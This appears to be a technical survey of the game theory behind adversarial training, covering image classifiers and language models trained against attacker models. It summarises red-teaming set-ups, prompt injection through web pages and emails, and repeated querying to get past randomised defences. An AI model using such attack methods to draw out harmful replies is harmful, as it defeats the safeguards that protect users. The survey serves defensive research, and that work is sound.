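# Local minimax points in attacker-defender training of neural networks

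## Attacker-defender training as a min-max problem

Attacker-defender training is a way to make a neural network harder to attack. A developer trains the network, the defender, on attacks from a second process, the attacker, which keeps improving as the defender changes. The older name is adversarial training, and much of the early work was on image classifiers. An attacker can alter the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph so that the classifier mislabels it, even though it looks the same to a person. Developers now train language models (networks that generate text) similarly, against a second model that writes prompts meant to draw out harmful replies.

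Both uses fit one formula. Let x stand for the defender's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let y stand for the attack. The loss f(x, y) is a single number that measures how badly the defender does under that attack. The defender's side of the training lowers it and the attacker's side raises it:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y)

For a fixed defender x, the formula's inner maximum, written phi(x), is the worst-case loss, meaning the largest loss that any allowed attack can cause. The outer minimum selects the defender whose worst-case loss is lowest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, brought this formulation to deep networks from robust optimisation, a field whose roots they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. The formulation is attractive because it covers a whole class of attacks. If phi(x) is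 small enough, no attack in the class succeeds, including those that nobody has thought of yet. It is hard to find such an x, or even to compute phi(x) for a given x.

### An image classifier and a language model

For images, y is a small change to the input. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter every pixel by up to a fixed amount: 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST (handwritten digits), and 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Each image gets its own y, and f averages the classifier's error over the altered images. Within this limit, an attacker taking a single well-aimed step cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy on test digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

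In the language-model case, y is usually the weights of another network. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers with 7 and 14 billion weights against a defender with 7 billion. The attacker receives a harmful objective and writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a third model scores from 0 to 1 how fully the reply satisfies the objective. That score, averaged over objectives, prompts and replies, serves as f. The attacker's reward rises with the score, and the defender's reward is one minus the score.

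A defender trained on this alone could reach a near-perfect loss by refusing every request. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore mix in harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them helpfully. They also reward the attacker for prompts that are coherent and stick to the objective. The game can still be written with a single f if the helpfulness term depends only on x and the prompt-quality term only on y. In that case, one can subtract the helpfulness term from f and add the prompt-quality term to it. Each player's gradient is the same as it would be with separate objectives, because the other player's added term does not depend on its weights.

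Not every set-up can be written with a single function f. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the players' interests should not be exact opposites. If the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. They therefore give each player its own reward function, and reward the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

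OpenAI's system also departs from the min-max formula. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker against a population of defenders, on a scale comparable to the company's large reinforcement-learning runs, and then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. Much of that work concerns prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the defender reads, such as a web page or an email. The rewards there are typically asymmetric, because the attacker is rewarded for a successful attack and the defender for both resisting it and finishing its original task. The min-max formula is therefore an idealisation that fits some current systems more closely than others, though most of the theory still assumes it.

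### Bowls, domes and neural networks

For a defender with a single weight, we can plot the loss as the height of a curve, with the weight on the horizontal axis. The gradient is the slope of this curve at the current weight, and training takes small steps downhill. With many weights, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight.

A curve is convex if it is shaped like a bowl, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. Walking downhill in a bowl leads to the lowest point from any start. A concave curve is a dome, and walking uphill on it leads to the highest point. A min-max problem is convex-concave when the loss is a bowl in the defender's variables for every fixed attack and a dome in the attacker's variables for every fixed defender. A simple example is f(x, y) = x² − y², where the defender controls x and the attacker controls y. At x = 0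 and y = 0, the defender is at the bottom of its bowl and the attacker is at the top of its dome, so neither can gain by changing its own variable by any amount.

In neural networks, the error loses this bowl shape as a function of the weights. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a weight w and then by the same w again, and is trained to turn the input 1 into the output 1. Its squared error is (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 but equals 1 at w = 0, halfway between them. A bowl can't have a hump between two equally low points. The error is still a bowl as a function of the network's *output*, but the output comes from multiplying weights together, which removes the bowl shape. Real networks stack many such multiplications with further nonlinear steps in between.

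Several theoretical papers build on this gap between outputs and weights. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) studies games that are convex for one player and concave for the other in the functions the networks represent, but not in the networks' parameters. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) uses a related property, hidden convexity, to show that training can succeed for sufficiently wide two-layer networks under particular conditions on the loss and the starting weights. Paulus and colleagues likewise obtain concave objectives by treating each model as a table with a separate probability for every possible text. None of these results makes the loss convex in the weights, which are what training adjusts.

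The attacker's problem has the same difficulty. When y is a set of weights, the argument above applies directly. When y is a change to an image, the pixels pass through all the defender's layers before they affect the loss, so the loss has many separate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues found many such maxima spread widely across the allowed changes to a single image. An attacker that increases the loss step by step may stop at one of them even though a higher one exists elsewhere. The loss measured in training can therefore be lower than phi(x), which makes the defender look safer than it is.

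The full problem is therefore nonconvex-nonconcave, and much of the classical theory no longer applies. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) recounts how economists and game theorists built their theory of equilibrium on payoffs that are concave, or nearly so, in each player's own strategy. With deep networks, neither player's payoff satisfies that assumption.

### Gradient descent-ascent

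The basic training method ignores these difficulties and follows the slopes. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, write gradient descent-ascent (GDA) as two updates, repeated many times:

x ← x − (η/γ) · ∂f/∂x

y ← y + η · ∂f/∂y

Both updates use the slopes at the current pair (x, y), with the defender stepping down and the attacker stepping up. The step size is set by η, and γ sets how much faster the attacker moves than the defender. For small steps, a ratio of γ = 10 amounts to roughly ten attacker steps for every defender step.

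Mądry and colleagues fix the classifier while the attacker increases the loss by gradient ascent from a random starting point, taking 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR10. After each step, the attacker projects the altered image back into the allowed range. They then take one descent step on the classifier, using the gradient at the resulting attack. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, this step also lowers phi if the loss is smooth and the attack is exactly the worst one. The theorem does not strictly apply here because their networks are not smooth and their attacks are only approximately the worst, but the training loss under attack still fell steadily.

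The attacker's slope is harder to obtain for text because a prompt consists of discrete words. Bullwinkel and colleagues estimate it with reinforcement learning. The attacker makes several attempts at the same objective, and the update makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. After a set number of updates, they freeze the attacker and train the defender the same way, then swap again. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also alternate between training the two models in *MAGIC*.

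Following slopes may not lead the players to a resting point, even when the loss has no humps. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the loss f(x, y) = xy, which is a straight line in each variable and so counts as both convex and concave. The natural resting point is x = y = 0. If both players start at 0.5 and take steps of size 0.1, they circle that point and drift outward, from a distance of 0.707 to 0.907 after fifty steps. They drift because each player chooses a step that is sensible for the other's current position, but the other moves too.

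### Who moves first

The order of min and max in the formula determines who moves first. The outer player commits to a move, and the inner player sees it and responds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the outer player as leader and the inner player as follower.

For convex-concave losses, with mild conditions on the players' options, the order of moves doesn't affect the final value, but for other losses it can change the value greatly. Take f(x, y) = sin(x + y), a function that Jin and colleagues use for a related purpose. If the defender chooses x first, the attacker can always choose y so that the sine equals 1, its highest value. If the attacker chooses y first, the defender can always choose x so that the sine equals −1, its lowest value. In general, the loss when the attacker moves first can never exceed the loss when the attacker moves second, because an attacker who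 sees the defender's choice is free to ignore it.

In deployment, the attacker moves second. A developer freezes the defender's weights and releases the model, and hostile users then search for attacks against those weights for as long as they like. The formula has the same order, with the defender's min outside and the attacker's max inside. Garrido-Merchán compares frozen weights to a credible commitment in game theory, a first move that the other side can rely on.

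The defender's x is a rule that fixes the probability of every reply to every possible prompt. The developer sets this rule before the attacker types anything, so the defender moves first even though the attacker speaks first in a conversation. Wen and colleagues model a conversation as a game in which the attacker selects a prompt and the defender then selects a reply. In each round of the game in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender commits to a response and the attacker follows with a new prompt. Both models are reasonable for a chat of several turns, but they describe the order of messages, not when the defender's rule is chosen.

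A network generally cannot store a separate best reply for each prompt, because all its replies depend on the same weights. A change that makes it more robust to one prompt may make it less robust to another, and an attacker who moves after the weights are frozen can search for prompts where this happened. If the defender could store a separate best reply for each prompt, improving one reply would not worsen any other. The order of min and max would then not matter, and replying after seeing the prompt would be enough protection.

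Published objectives do not always follow this order. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one set of weights to play both roles. Their objective is a safety reward, with the attacker's minimum on the outside and the defender's maximum on the inside. The attacker therefore commits first and the defender adapts, the reverse of deployment. In terms of loss, their order gives the lower value whenever the two orders differ, so a good result for their objective as written does not by itself bound what a later attacker can do.

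Garrido-Merchán observes that the leader's advantage disappears in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This holds for classical games in which players may randomise over a finite list of actions. It does not carry over to a single choice of network weights, where no general theorem guarantees that the game has the same value whichever player moves first.

The training schedule also affects the order of play. As Garrido-Merchán points out, an attacker that trains to convergence before each defender update is a true follower, whereas two players that update at the same rate are playing a simultaneous game, which can have a different solution. Mądry and colleagues' method uses many attack steps, which brings it closer to the deployment order. Joint training of two language models at similar speeds is closer to the simultaneous game, even when the developer intends to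 freeze the defender afterwards.

### Existence, reach and promise

Whether attacker-defender training has a solution depends on the order of moves. Jin and colleagues show that when the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets, a defender who moves first always has a choice that gives the lowest possible worst-case loss. If the players move simultaneously, there may be no pair of choices that neither player would want to change.

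Whether training reaches a solution is a separate question. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) note that efficient methods exist for convex-concave problems, and prove that without this structure, even a much weaker target can take exponentially many queries to find in the worst case. Training may do better in practice, but a flat training curve does not show what kind of point the players have reached.

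A low value of phi(x) would mean that the loss is low under every allowed attack. GDA compares the current attack only with slightly different ones, so its convergence is evidence only about similar attacks. The developer needs to know how well the network holds up when someone attacks the frozen weights from scratch, perhaps with a kind of attack that never came up in training.

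## Global equilibria and when they exist

The best outcome a developer could hope for is a pair (x*, y*) that neither player would want to leave, even if it could jump to any other choice. Game theorists call such a pair a global Nash equilibrium. For every allowed defender x and every allowed attack y, it satisfies

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

By the left inequality, no attack harms x* more than y* does. By the right one, no other defender does better than x* against y*. A global minimax point keeps the left inequality and weakens the right one:

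f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′)

Here x* has the lowest worst-case loss phi, and y* is an attack that produces this loss against x*. Each rival defender x faces the attack that is worst for it, rather than y*.

Once the developer freezes the weights, only the left inequality matters, and both definitions include it. It means that f(x*, y*) is an upper bound on the loss from every allowed attack, even attacks very unlike those in training. Neither definition guarantees that this bound is low. A Nash equilibrium also requires that the defender would gain nothing from knowing y* in advance.

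Every global Nash equilibrium (x*, y*) is a global minimax point, because f(x, y*) can't exceed the largest loss that an attack can cause against x. If such an equilibrium exists, the order of moves doesn't change the value of the game. An attacker who commits to y* guarantees a loss of at least f(x*, y*), and a defender who commits to x* guarantees a loss of at most f(x*, y*). Since moving first never helps the attacker, both orders must give this value. So if the two orders give different values, the game has no global Nash equilibrium.

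### A game with no equilibrium

If x and y in the earlier example f(x, y) = sin(x + y) are angles, then 2π is the same position as 0 and the domain has no boundary. The min-max value, where the defender moves first, is 1, and the max-min value, where the attacker moves first, is −1. Because these values differ, there is no global Nash equilibrium.

Jin and colleagues prove something stronger, that there is no pair from which both players would refuse even small moves. At such a pair both slopes must be zero. Both slopes equal cos(x + y), so the only candidates are the stationary points, where x + y = (k + 1/2)π for a whole number k. The second derivative, which measures how the curve bends, must then be at least zero in x (the defender is at the bottom of a valley) and at most zero in y (the attacker is on top of a hill). In this game both second derivatives equal −sin(x + y):

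| Stationary points | Loss | Second derivative in x and in y | Who wants to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| k even, e.g. x + y = π/2 | 1 | −1 | The defender, who is on a hilltop |
| k odd, e.g. x + y = 3π/2 | −1 | 1 | The attacker, who is in a valley |

The two second derivatives always have the same sign, so one player can always do better by moving alone. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis measure how far a pair is from equilibrium by its Nash gap, which is the highest loss the attacker could reach by moving alone minus the lowest loss the defender could reach by moving alone. The gap is zero exactly at a global Nash equilibrium. In the sine game it is 2 at every pair, so training cannot shrink it.

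### Why a first mover always has a best choice

The sine game has global minimax points, as does any game with a continuous loss and compact (closed and bounded) sets of choices. This is because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its highest and lowest values (the extreme value theorem).

By the theorem, each fixed defender x has a worst attack, so phi(x) exists. A small enough change in x changes f(x, y) only slightly for all attacks y at once, so the maximum over attacks also changes only slightly, and phi is therefore continuous. The theorem then applies to phi, so some defender x* has the lowest worst-case loss. Together, x* and a worst attack against it form a global minimax point.

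If the choices are unbounded, a best one may not exist. For example, if the defender could choose any positive x and the loss were 1/x, a larger x would always be better, so no choice would be best. Pixel changes are limited by design, but weights usually have no limit unless the developer imposes one.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a global minimax defender performs well. In the sine game, phi(x) = 1 for every x, so every defender is a global minimax defender and incurs the highest possible loss.

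### Letting the players randomise

A player can do better by becoming unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, and a player who uses one draws its actual choice at random. The loss is then the expected value of f. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that if f is continuous and both players choose from compact sets, a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists, and the order of moves stops mattering:

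min over μ of max over ν of E[f(x, y)] = max over ν of min over μ of E[f(x, y)]

Here μ is the defender's distribution, ν is the attacker's, and E is the average over both draws. The humps in f don't matter because the players now choose probabilities. If the defender plays one choice 30% of the time and another 70%, its expected loss is 30% of the first choice's loss plus 70% of the second's. The expected loss is therefore linear in each player's probabilities, which makes it convex in the defender's and concave in the attacker's.

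Suppose the defender in the sine game draws x uniformly from the circle. Then x + y is also uniform on the circle for any y the attacker picks, and the sine averages to zero over a full turn. If the attacker also draws uniformly, the defender can't change the average either. The two uniform strategies are therefore a mixed equilibrium, and the game's value is 0, halfway between the two earlier values.

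The attacker may know the defender's distribution but must not see the sampled x before choosing y. Otherwise, the game is the original one, and the attacker gets a loss of 1.

### Replacing the distribution with N defenders

A developer can't train a separate network for every point in a continuous distribution. In the sine game two defenders are enough: choose x or x + π, each with probability one half, and the two sines cancel for every attack. Jin and colleagues prove that a finite number always suffices, approximately, under mild conditions. They solve

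min over x₁, …, x_N of max over y of (1/N) · [f(x₁, y) + … + f(x_N, y)]

and show that the result is at most ε above the mixed equilibrium's value whenever

N ≥ c · d₂ · (LD/ε)² · log(LD/ε)

In this formula, d₂ is the number of variables the attacker controls, L limits how fast the loss can change, D limits how far apart two choices can be, and c is an unspecified constant.

The proof uses N defenders drawn at random from the equilibrium distribution. By a standard bound on sampling error, their average loss against any one attack is very likely close to the average over the whole distribution. To extend this to all attacks, the proof uses a finite grid fine enough that every attack is close to a grid point with nearly the same loss. The number of grid points grows exponentially in d₂, but the chance of a large sampling error at any one of them shrinks exponentially in N. With N proportional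 to d₂, the error is therefore small at every grid point with probability at least one half, so a suitable list of N defenders must exist.

The number of defenders the formula requires depends on the attacker's size, not the defender's, and it can be very large. For a single CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and an ε equal to a tenth of LD, the formula gives about 700,000c defenders. This number is sufficient but not necessary, as the sine game shows, and it is little help in planning. The developer would also have to find a *global* minimax point of the enlarged problem, which is still nonconvex.

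Deploying such a mixture would mean storing N sets of weights and secretly drawing one for each request. Each reply would take no more computation than a single model's. But the guarantee covers only the average loss on a single attempt. If every prompt gets a harmful reply from half of the models, an attacker who can send the same prompt ten times, with an independent draw each time, succeeds at least once with probability 99.9%. A bound on the average loss may therefore be the wrong guarantee for a chatbot that anyone can query repeatedly.

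### Generative adversarial networks

Equilibria can be missing in games between networks as well as in toy examples like the sine function. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator imitates real data and a discriminator tries to tell the imitations from the real data. The generator moves first, so it has the defender's role.

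If the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the generator does so and the discriminator gives every input the same score. Practical generators usually can't, partly because developers restrict them to stabilise training. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that for several common types of GAN, a restricted generator can leave the game with no Nash equilibrium.

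A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is random noise with standard deviation 1 and w is between −1 and 1, so its output always has a smaller spread than the real data. The discriminator scores each number using a function whose slope is between −1 and 1. It is trained to maximise the average score of real data minus that of generated data, while the generator is trained to minimise it.

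The generator comes closest to the data at w = 1 and u = 0. The real data lie further from 0 on average than its output, so the discriminator's best reply is to score each number by its distance from 0. But against that fixed score, the generator gains by increasing u, which shifts its whole output away from 0 and makes it a worse imitation of the data. The best generator is therefore not part of a Nash equilibrium. No other generator can be either, because every Nash equilibrium is a global minimax point.

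Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the direction of the restriction. If the real data have a spread below 1 and the generator's spread can't go below 1, the discriminator's best score is higher for points closer to 0. The generator then can't improve its result by moving, so an equilibrium exists.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard types of GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen while the discriminator was fixed. It fell quickly in all six experiments, and the quality of the generated pictures deteriorated. The generators had done well only against a discriminator that kept training, which gives reason to doubt that successful training ends at a Nash equilibrium.

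They propose the proximal equilibrium as a replacement, in which the discriminator may adjust its reply when the generator moves but is penalized for moving far. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes how the solutions range from the global minimax point, when there is no penalty, to the Nash equilibrium, when the penalty is prohibitive.

### Randomised image classifiers

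*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for image classifiers, no Nash equilibrium exists without randomisation if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering images. Such an attacker alters only images near the classifier's decision boundary, where an alteration can change the label. The classifier's best response is to relabel that zone, which moves the boundary, so the old attack works poorly. The paper also proves that choosing at random between a classifier and the best response to the worst attack on it, with suitable probabilities, gives a lower worst-case loss than using the classifier alone.

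They built a mixture on this principle from two networks, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and the other trained only on attacks against the first. On CIFAR10, the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

This gain disappeared under a stronger attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, point out that the test attack followed the gradient of the two networks' average loss, which can lead to a compromise between two good attacks that fools neither network. Their own attack takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's accuracy. In their replication, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under the new one, below the single network's 45.7%. The best mixture put all its weight on the first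 network. The theorem about mixtures still holds, but it concerns exact best replies and an attacker who is penalized for each attack, so it gave little reason to expect a gain from two trained networks under a standard test.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the order of moves makes no difference when both sides can randomise. This holds even when the loss counts errors, although such a loss is not continuous and Glicksberg's theorem as stated above does not cover it. An exact equilibrium may require further conditions on the set of classifiers, but approximate equilibria always exist.

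In their example, half of the data points sit at 0 and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. The attacker can make either classifier mislabel every point. If the defender flips a coin between them, the attacker must guess which way to push each point at 0 and fails half the time, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker also flips a coin to choose the direction, neither side can improve.

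On CIFAR10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks against attacks on the current mixture. The gain over standard adversarial training was a little more than one percentage point, and training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives the exact condition under which mixing two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing helps if and only if P is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture then uses each classifier with probability 1/2 and has an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. The example above has η₁ = η₂ = 1 and P = 1/2, which gives an error rate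 of 3/4.

The condition explains why the mixture by Pinot and colleagues failed. Its second network had no defence against attacks aimed at it, so η₂ was 1, while η₁ was about 0.54 in the replication. Mixing would have helped only if, on about 84% of the inputs where the first network was vulnerable, no single change could fool both networks. In practice, attacks on one network often work on another. Even in the best case, a mixture of two classifiers has an error rate no lower than half the worse classifier's or the whole of the better one's, whichever is lower.

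A mixture may also do worse than a single classifier from outside the set. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove that when there are only two labels, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that outperforms it. In the example by Meunier and colleagues, a classifier that always answers +1 has an error rate of 1/2 whatever the attacker does, compared with 3/4 for the mixture. With more than two labels, randomising lowers the best achievable error rate for some data distributions.

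A developer who wants consistent answers can sometimes remove the randomness afterwards. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) fixes a set of random draws in advance and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible attacks. Voting helps on inputs where most of the classifiers resist the attack, but hurts where most of them fail.

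Another approach is to make the game small enough to solve. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) takes finite lists of known attacks and defences and treats the game between them as a table of losses. Linear programming then finds the mixed equilibrium efficiently. The resulting upper bound on the average loss applies only to the listed attacks.

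## Definitions of local optimality

Finding a global Nash equilibrium or a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works for every loss. Theorists therefore often settle for local solutions. In ordinary minimisation, a local solution is a point that no nearby point improves on. With two players, the definition also depends on whether the attack stays fixed when the defender considers a small move or the attacker may adjust it in response. The same pair of networks can satisfy one of the resulting definitions and fail the other.

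### Local Nash equilibrium

Under the first assumption, a pair (x*, y*) is a local Nash equilibrium if there is some distance δ > 0 such that, for every x within δ of x* and every y within δ of y*,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

These are the inequalities of the global Nash equilibrium, restricted to small moves. Before the work of Jin and colleagues, most studies of the local behaviour of gradient training defined a local solution this way.

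Derivatives can be used to check whether a point is locally optimal. The second derivatives of the loss are written f_xx for the defender's variables, f_yy for the attacker's, and f_xy for the mixed ones, which measure how the slope in the defender's variables changes when the attack changes. With one variable per player, these are three numbers. With many variables they are matrices, and f_xx ≥ 0 then means the loss does not curve downwards in any direction the defender can take.

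If the loss is smooth and neither player is at the edge of its allowed range, a local Nash equilibrium must be a stationary point with f_xx ≥ 0 and f_yy ≤ 0, as in the earlier sine game. Conversely, any stationary point with f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0 is a local Nash equilibrium.

Neither condition contains the mixed derivative f_xy, because each one covers changes by one player while the other stays fixed. These conditions suit a game in which both players move at once, but not deployment, where the attacker moves second.

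### Local minimax points

Jin and colleagues let the attacker reply. In their definition, (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a distance δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to zero as δ does, such that for every δ up to δ₀, every x within δ of x* and every y within δ of y*,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y* of f(x, y′)

The left inequality is the same as before. In the right inequality, the defender moves by up to δ, and the attacker then responds by moving up to h(δ). After the attacker's best response, the loss is no lower than at the starting point.

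The attacker needs a separate radius because a good reply may be larger than the defender's move. For example, f(x, y) = −x² + xy − 0.1y² has zero loss at the origin. If the defender moves to x = δ and the attacker can also move only δ, the attacker does best at y = δ, where the loss is −0.1δ², so the defender has gained. But an attacker who can move 2δ can raise the loss to 0.6δ², which leaves the defender worse off than at the origin.

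A shared radius would also make the answer depend on the units. If the same attack is measured in units ten times larger, so that y = 10z, the loss becomes −x² + 10xz − 10z². The best reply is now z = x/2, which is within δ and gives a loss of 1.5x². The origin fails the test in the old units and passes it in the new ones, although the game is the same. There is no natural way to compare the size of a change in a network's weights with the size of a change in an image's pixels, so a definition shouldn't depend on such a comparison.

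In some games, no fixed ratio between the two radii is large enough. The loss −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ equals −(x − y³)², so the attacker's best reply to x is the cube root of x. If the defender moves 0.001, the best reply is 0.1, which is 100 times as long. If the defender moves 0.000001, the best reply is 10,000 times as long. Setting h(δ) = δ^(1/3) makes the attacker's radius large enough to include these replies.

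The radius h(δ) must go to zero as δ does, no matter how long the attacker's replies are relative to the defender's moves. Otherwise the test would depend on attacks at some fixed distance from y* and would no longer be local.

Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. If no small move helps the defender while the attack stays fixed, none helps when the attacker can respond, because the attacker can always keep the same attack. The converse fails in the sine game, f(x, y) = sin(x + y), which has no local Nash equilibrium. At x + y = π/2 the loss is 1. If the defender shifts x slightly, the attacker can shift y by the same amount in the opposite direction and bring the loss back to 1. Every pair with x + y = π/2 is therefore a local minimax point, even though 1 is the highest loss in the game.

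### The local worst-case loss

An equivalent definition uses a local version of the worst-case loss phi. For a small radius ε, let

g_ε(x) = max over y within ε of y* of f(x, y)

The function g_ε(x) is the largest loss that an attacker can cause at x without moving more than ε from y*. Jin and colleagues prove that, for a continuous loss, (x*, y*) is a local minimax point exactly when y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y) and x* is a local minimum of g_ε for every sufficiently small ε > 0. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, show that this equivalence holds even if the loss is not continuous, and that it is enough to check one sequence of ε values that shrinks to zero.

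A sequence is enough because passing the test at a small radius guarantees passing it at a somewhat larger one. A larger radius gives the attacker more replies to every other x, so g_ε cannot fall there. At x* it stays the same, since y* is already the best attack in its neighbourhood. The test is therefore stricter for the defender at smaller radii.

Local minimax points must also be stationary if the loss has continuous gradients and neither player is at the edge of its range. The attacker's slope is zero because y* is a local maximum. Suppose the defender's slope were not zero. A small downhill step of length δ would then lower the loss by roughly δ times the slope. The attacker's reply has length at most h(δ), so it barely changes the defender's slope, and no reply that short does better than y* against the original x*. The loss would therefore end up below its value at (x*, y*) even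 after the attacker's reply, which contradicts the definition. This argument works only because h(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does.

### Curvature after the attacker replies

The second-order condition for local minimax points includes the mixed derivative. Suppose each player has one variable, (x*, y*) is stationary, and f_yy < 0. If the defender moves by u and the attacker by v, the loss is approximately

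f(x*, y*) + ½ f_xx u² + f_xy uv + ½ f_yy v²

The attacker sees u and chooses v to make this as large as possible. Setting the slope in v to zero gives f_xy u + f_yy v = 0, so the best reply is v = −(f_xy / f_yy) u. Substituting this back gives

f(x*, y*) + ½ (f_xx − f_xy² / f_yy) u²

The expression in brackets is the Schur complement, S, which is the curvature the defender faces once the attacker has replied. With many variables, the same steps give S = f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx, where f_yx is the transpose of f_xy.

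At a local minimax point, f_yy ≤ 0, and if f_yy < 0, then S = f_xx − f_xy² / f_yy ≥ 0. Conversely, any stationary point with f_yy < 0 and S > 0 is a local minimax point, which Jin and colleagues call strict. When f_yy < 0, the term −f_xy² / f_yy is never negative, so S is at least as large as f_xx. The defender can therefore be at a local maximum of f when the attack is fixed, but at a local minimum when the attacker can respond.

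Under a stronger assumption, S describes the full worst-case loss as well as the local one. *Finding Second-Order Stationary Points in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Li and Chen, 2021) assumes that for every defender the loss is strongly concave in y, with downward curvature of at least some fixed μ > 0. Each defender then has exactly one worst attack, and the matrix of second derivatives of phi is S, evaluated at that attack. When the defender moves, the worst attack moves at most ℓ/μ times as far, where ℓ bounds how fast the gradients can change, so the linear function h(δ) = (ℓ/μ)δ is enough. Deep networks don't satisfy this assumption over the whole range of attacks, but the same reasoning applies close to a sharply curved local maximum.

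### A point that is local minimax and not local Nash

Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². Its slopes are −2x + 5y for the defender and 5x − 2y for the attacker, and both are zero at the origin. The second derivatives are f_xx = −2, f_yy = −2 and f_xy = 5. The origin can't be a local Nash equilibrium because f_xx is negative. But the Schur complement is

S = −2 − 25/(−2) = 10.5

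so the origin is a strict local minimax point.

If the defender moves to x = 0.1 and the attack stays at 0, the loss falls from 0 to −0.01. The attacker's best reply is y = 2.5x = 0.25, which raises the loss to 0.0525, matching the formula's value of ½ × 10.5 × 0.1².

Jiang and Chen, in *Optimality Conditions for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems and Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyze the same loss with both variables between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is 5.25x² when x is within 0.4 of zero, and −x² + 5|x| − 1 otherwise. It is lowest at x = 0, so the origin is also a global minimax point. They also show that if both players must stay within δ of the origin, the order of moves matters however small δ is. The value is 0 when the defender moves first and −δ² when the attacker does.

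At a local minimax point, a developer could freeze the attack, train the defender a little longer, and see the loss fall. The gain would disappear once the attack was optimized again, so it would not show that training had stopped too early. For the same reason, the networks in which Farnia and Ozdaglar saw the generator loss fall with the discriminator frozen could still have been at a local minimax point.

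### Flat directions

The Schur complement requires inverting f_yy, which is impossible when the attacker's curvature is zero in some direction. This can arise in practice when y is the set of weights of an attacking network built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights and bias feeding into a ReLU unit by any positive number, and dividing the weights leading out of it by the same number, leaves the network's output and therefore the loss unchanged. As a result, f_yy has a flat direction at any stationary point where the unit is in use.

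The defender's weights have the same redundancy, which gives S a flat direction too. Neither f_yy < 0 nor S > 0 can then hold exactly, unless the training objective has a term that distinguishes between equivalent weights, such as a penalty on large weights. For many real networks, the strict test therefore applies only to an idealised version of the game.

Without f_yy < 0, the second derivatives can give the wrong impression. Zhang and colleagues use f(x, y) = −x² + xy³ at the origin. The only nonzero second derivative there is f_xx = −2, which suggests a hilltop for the defender. But the local worst-case loss is

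g_ε(x) = ε³|x| − x²

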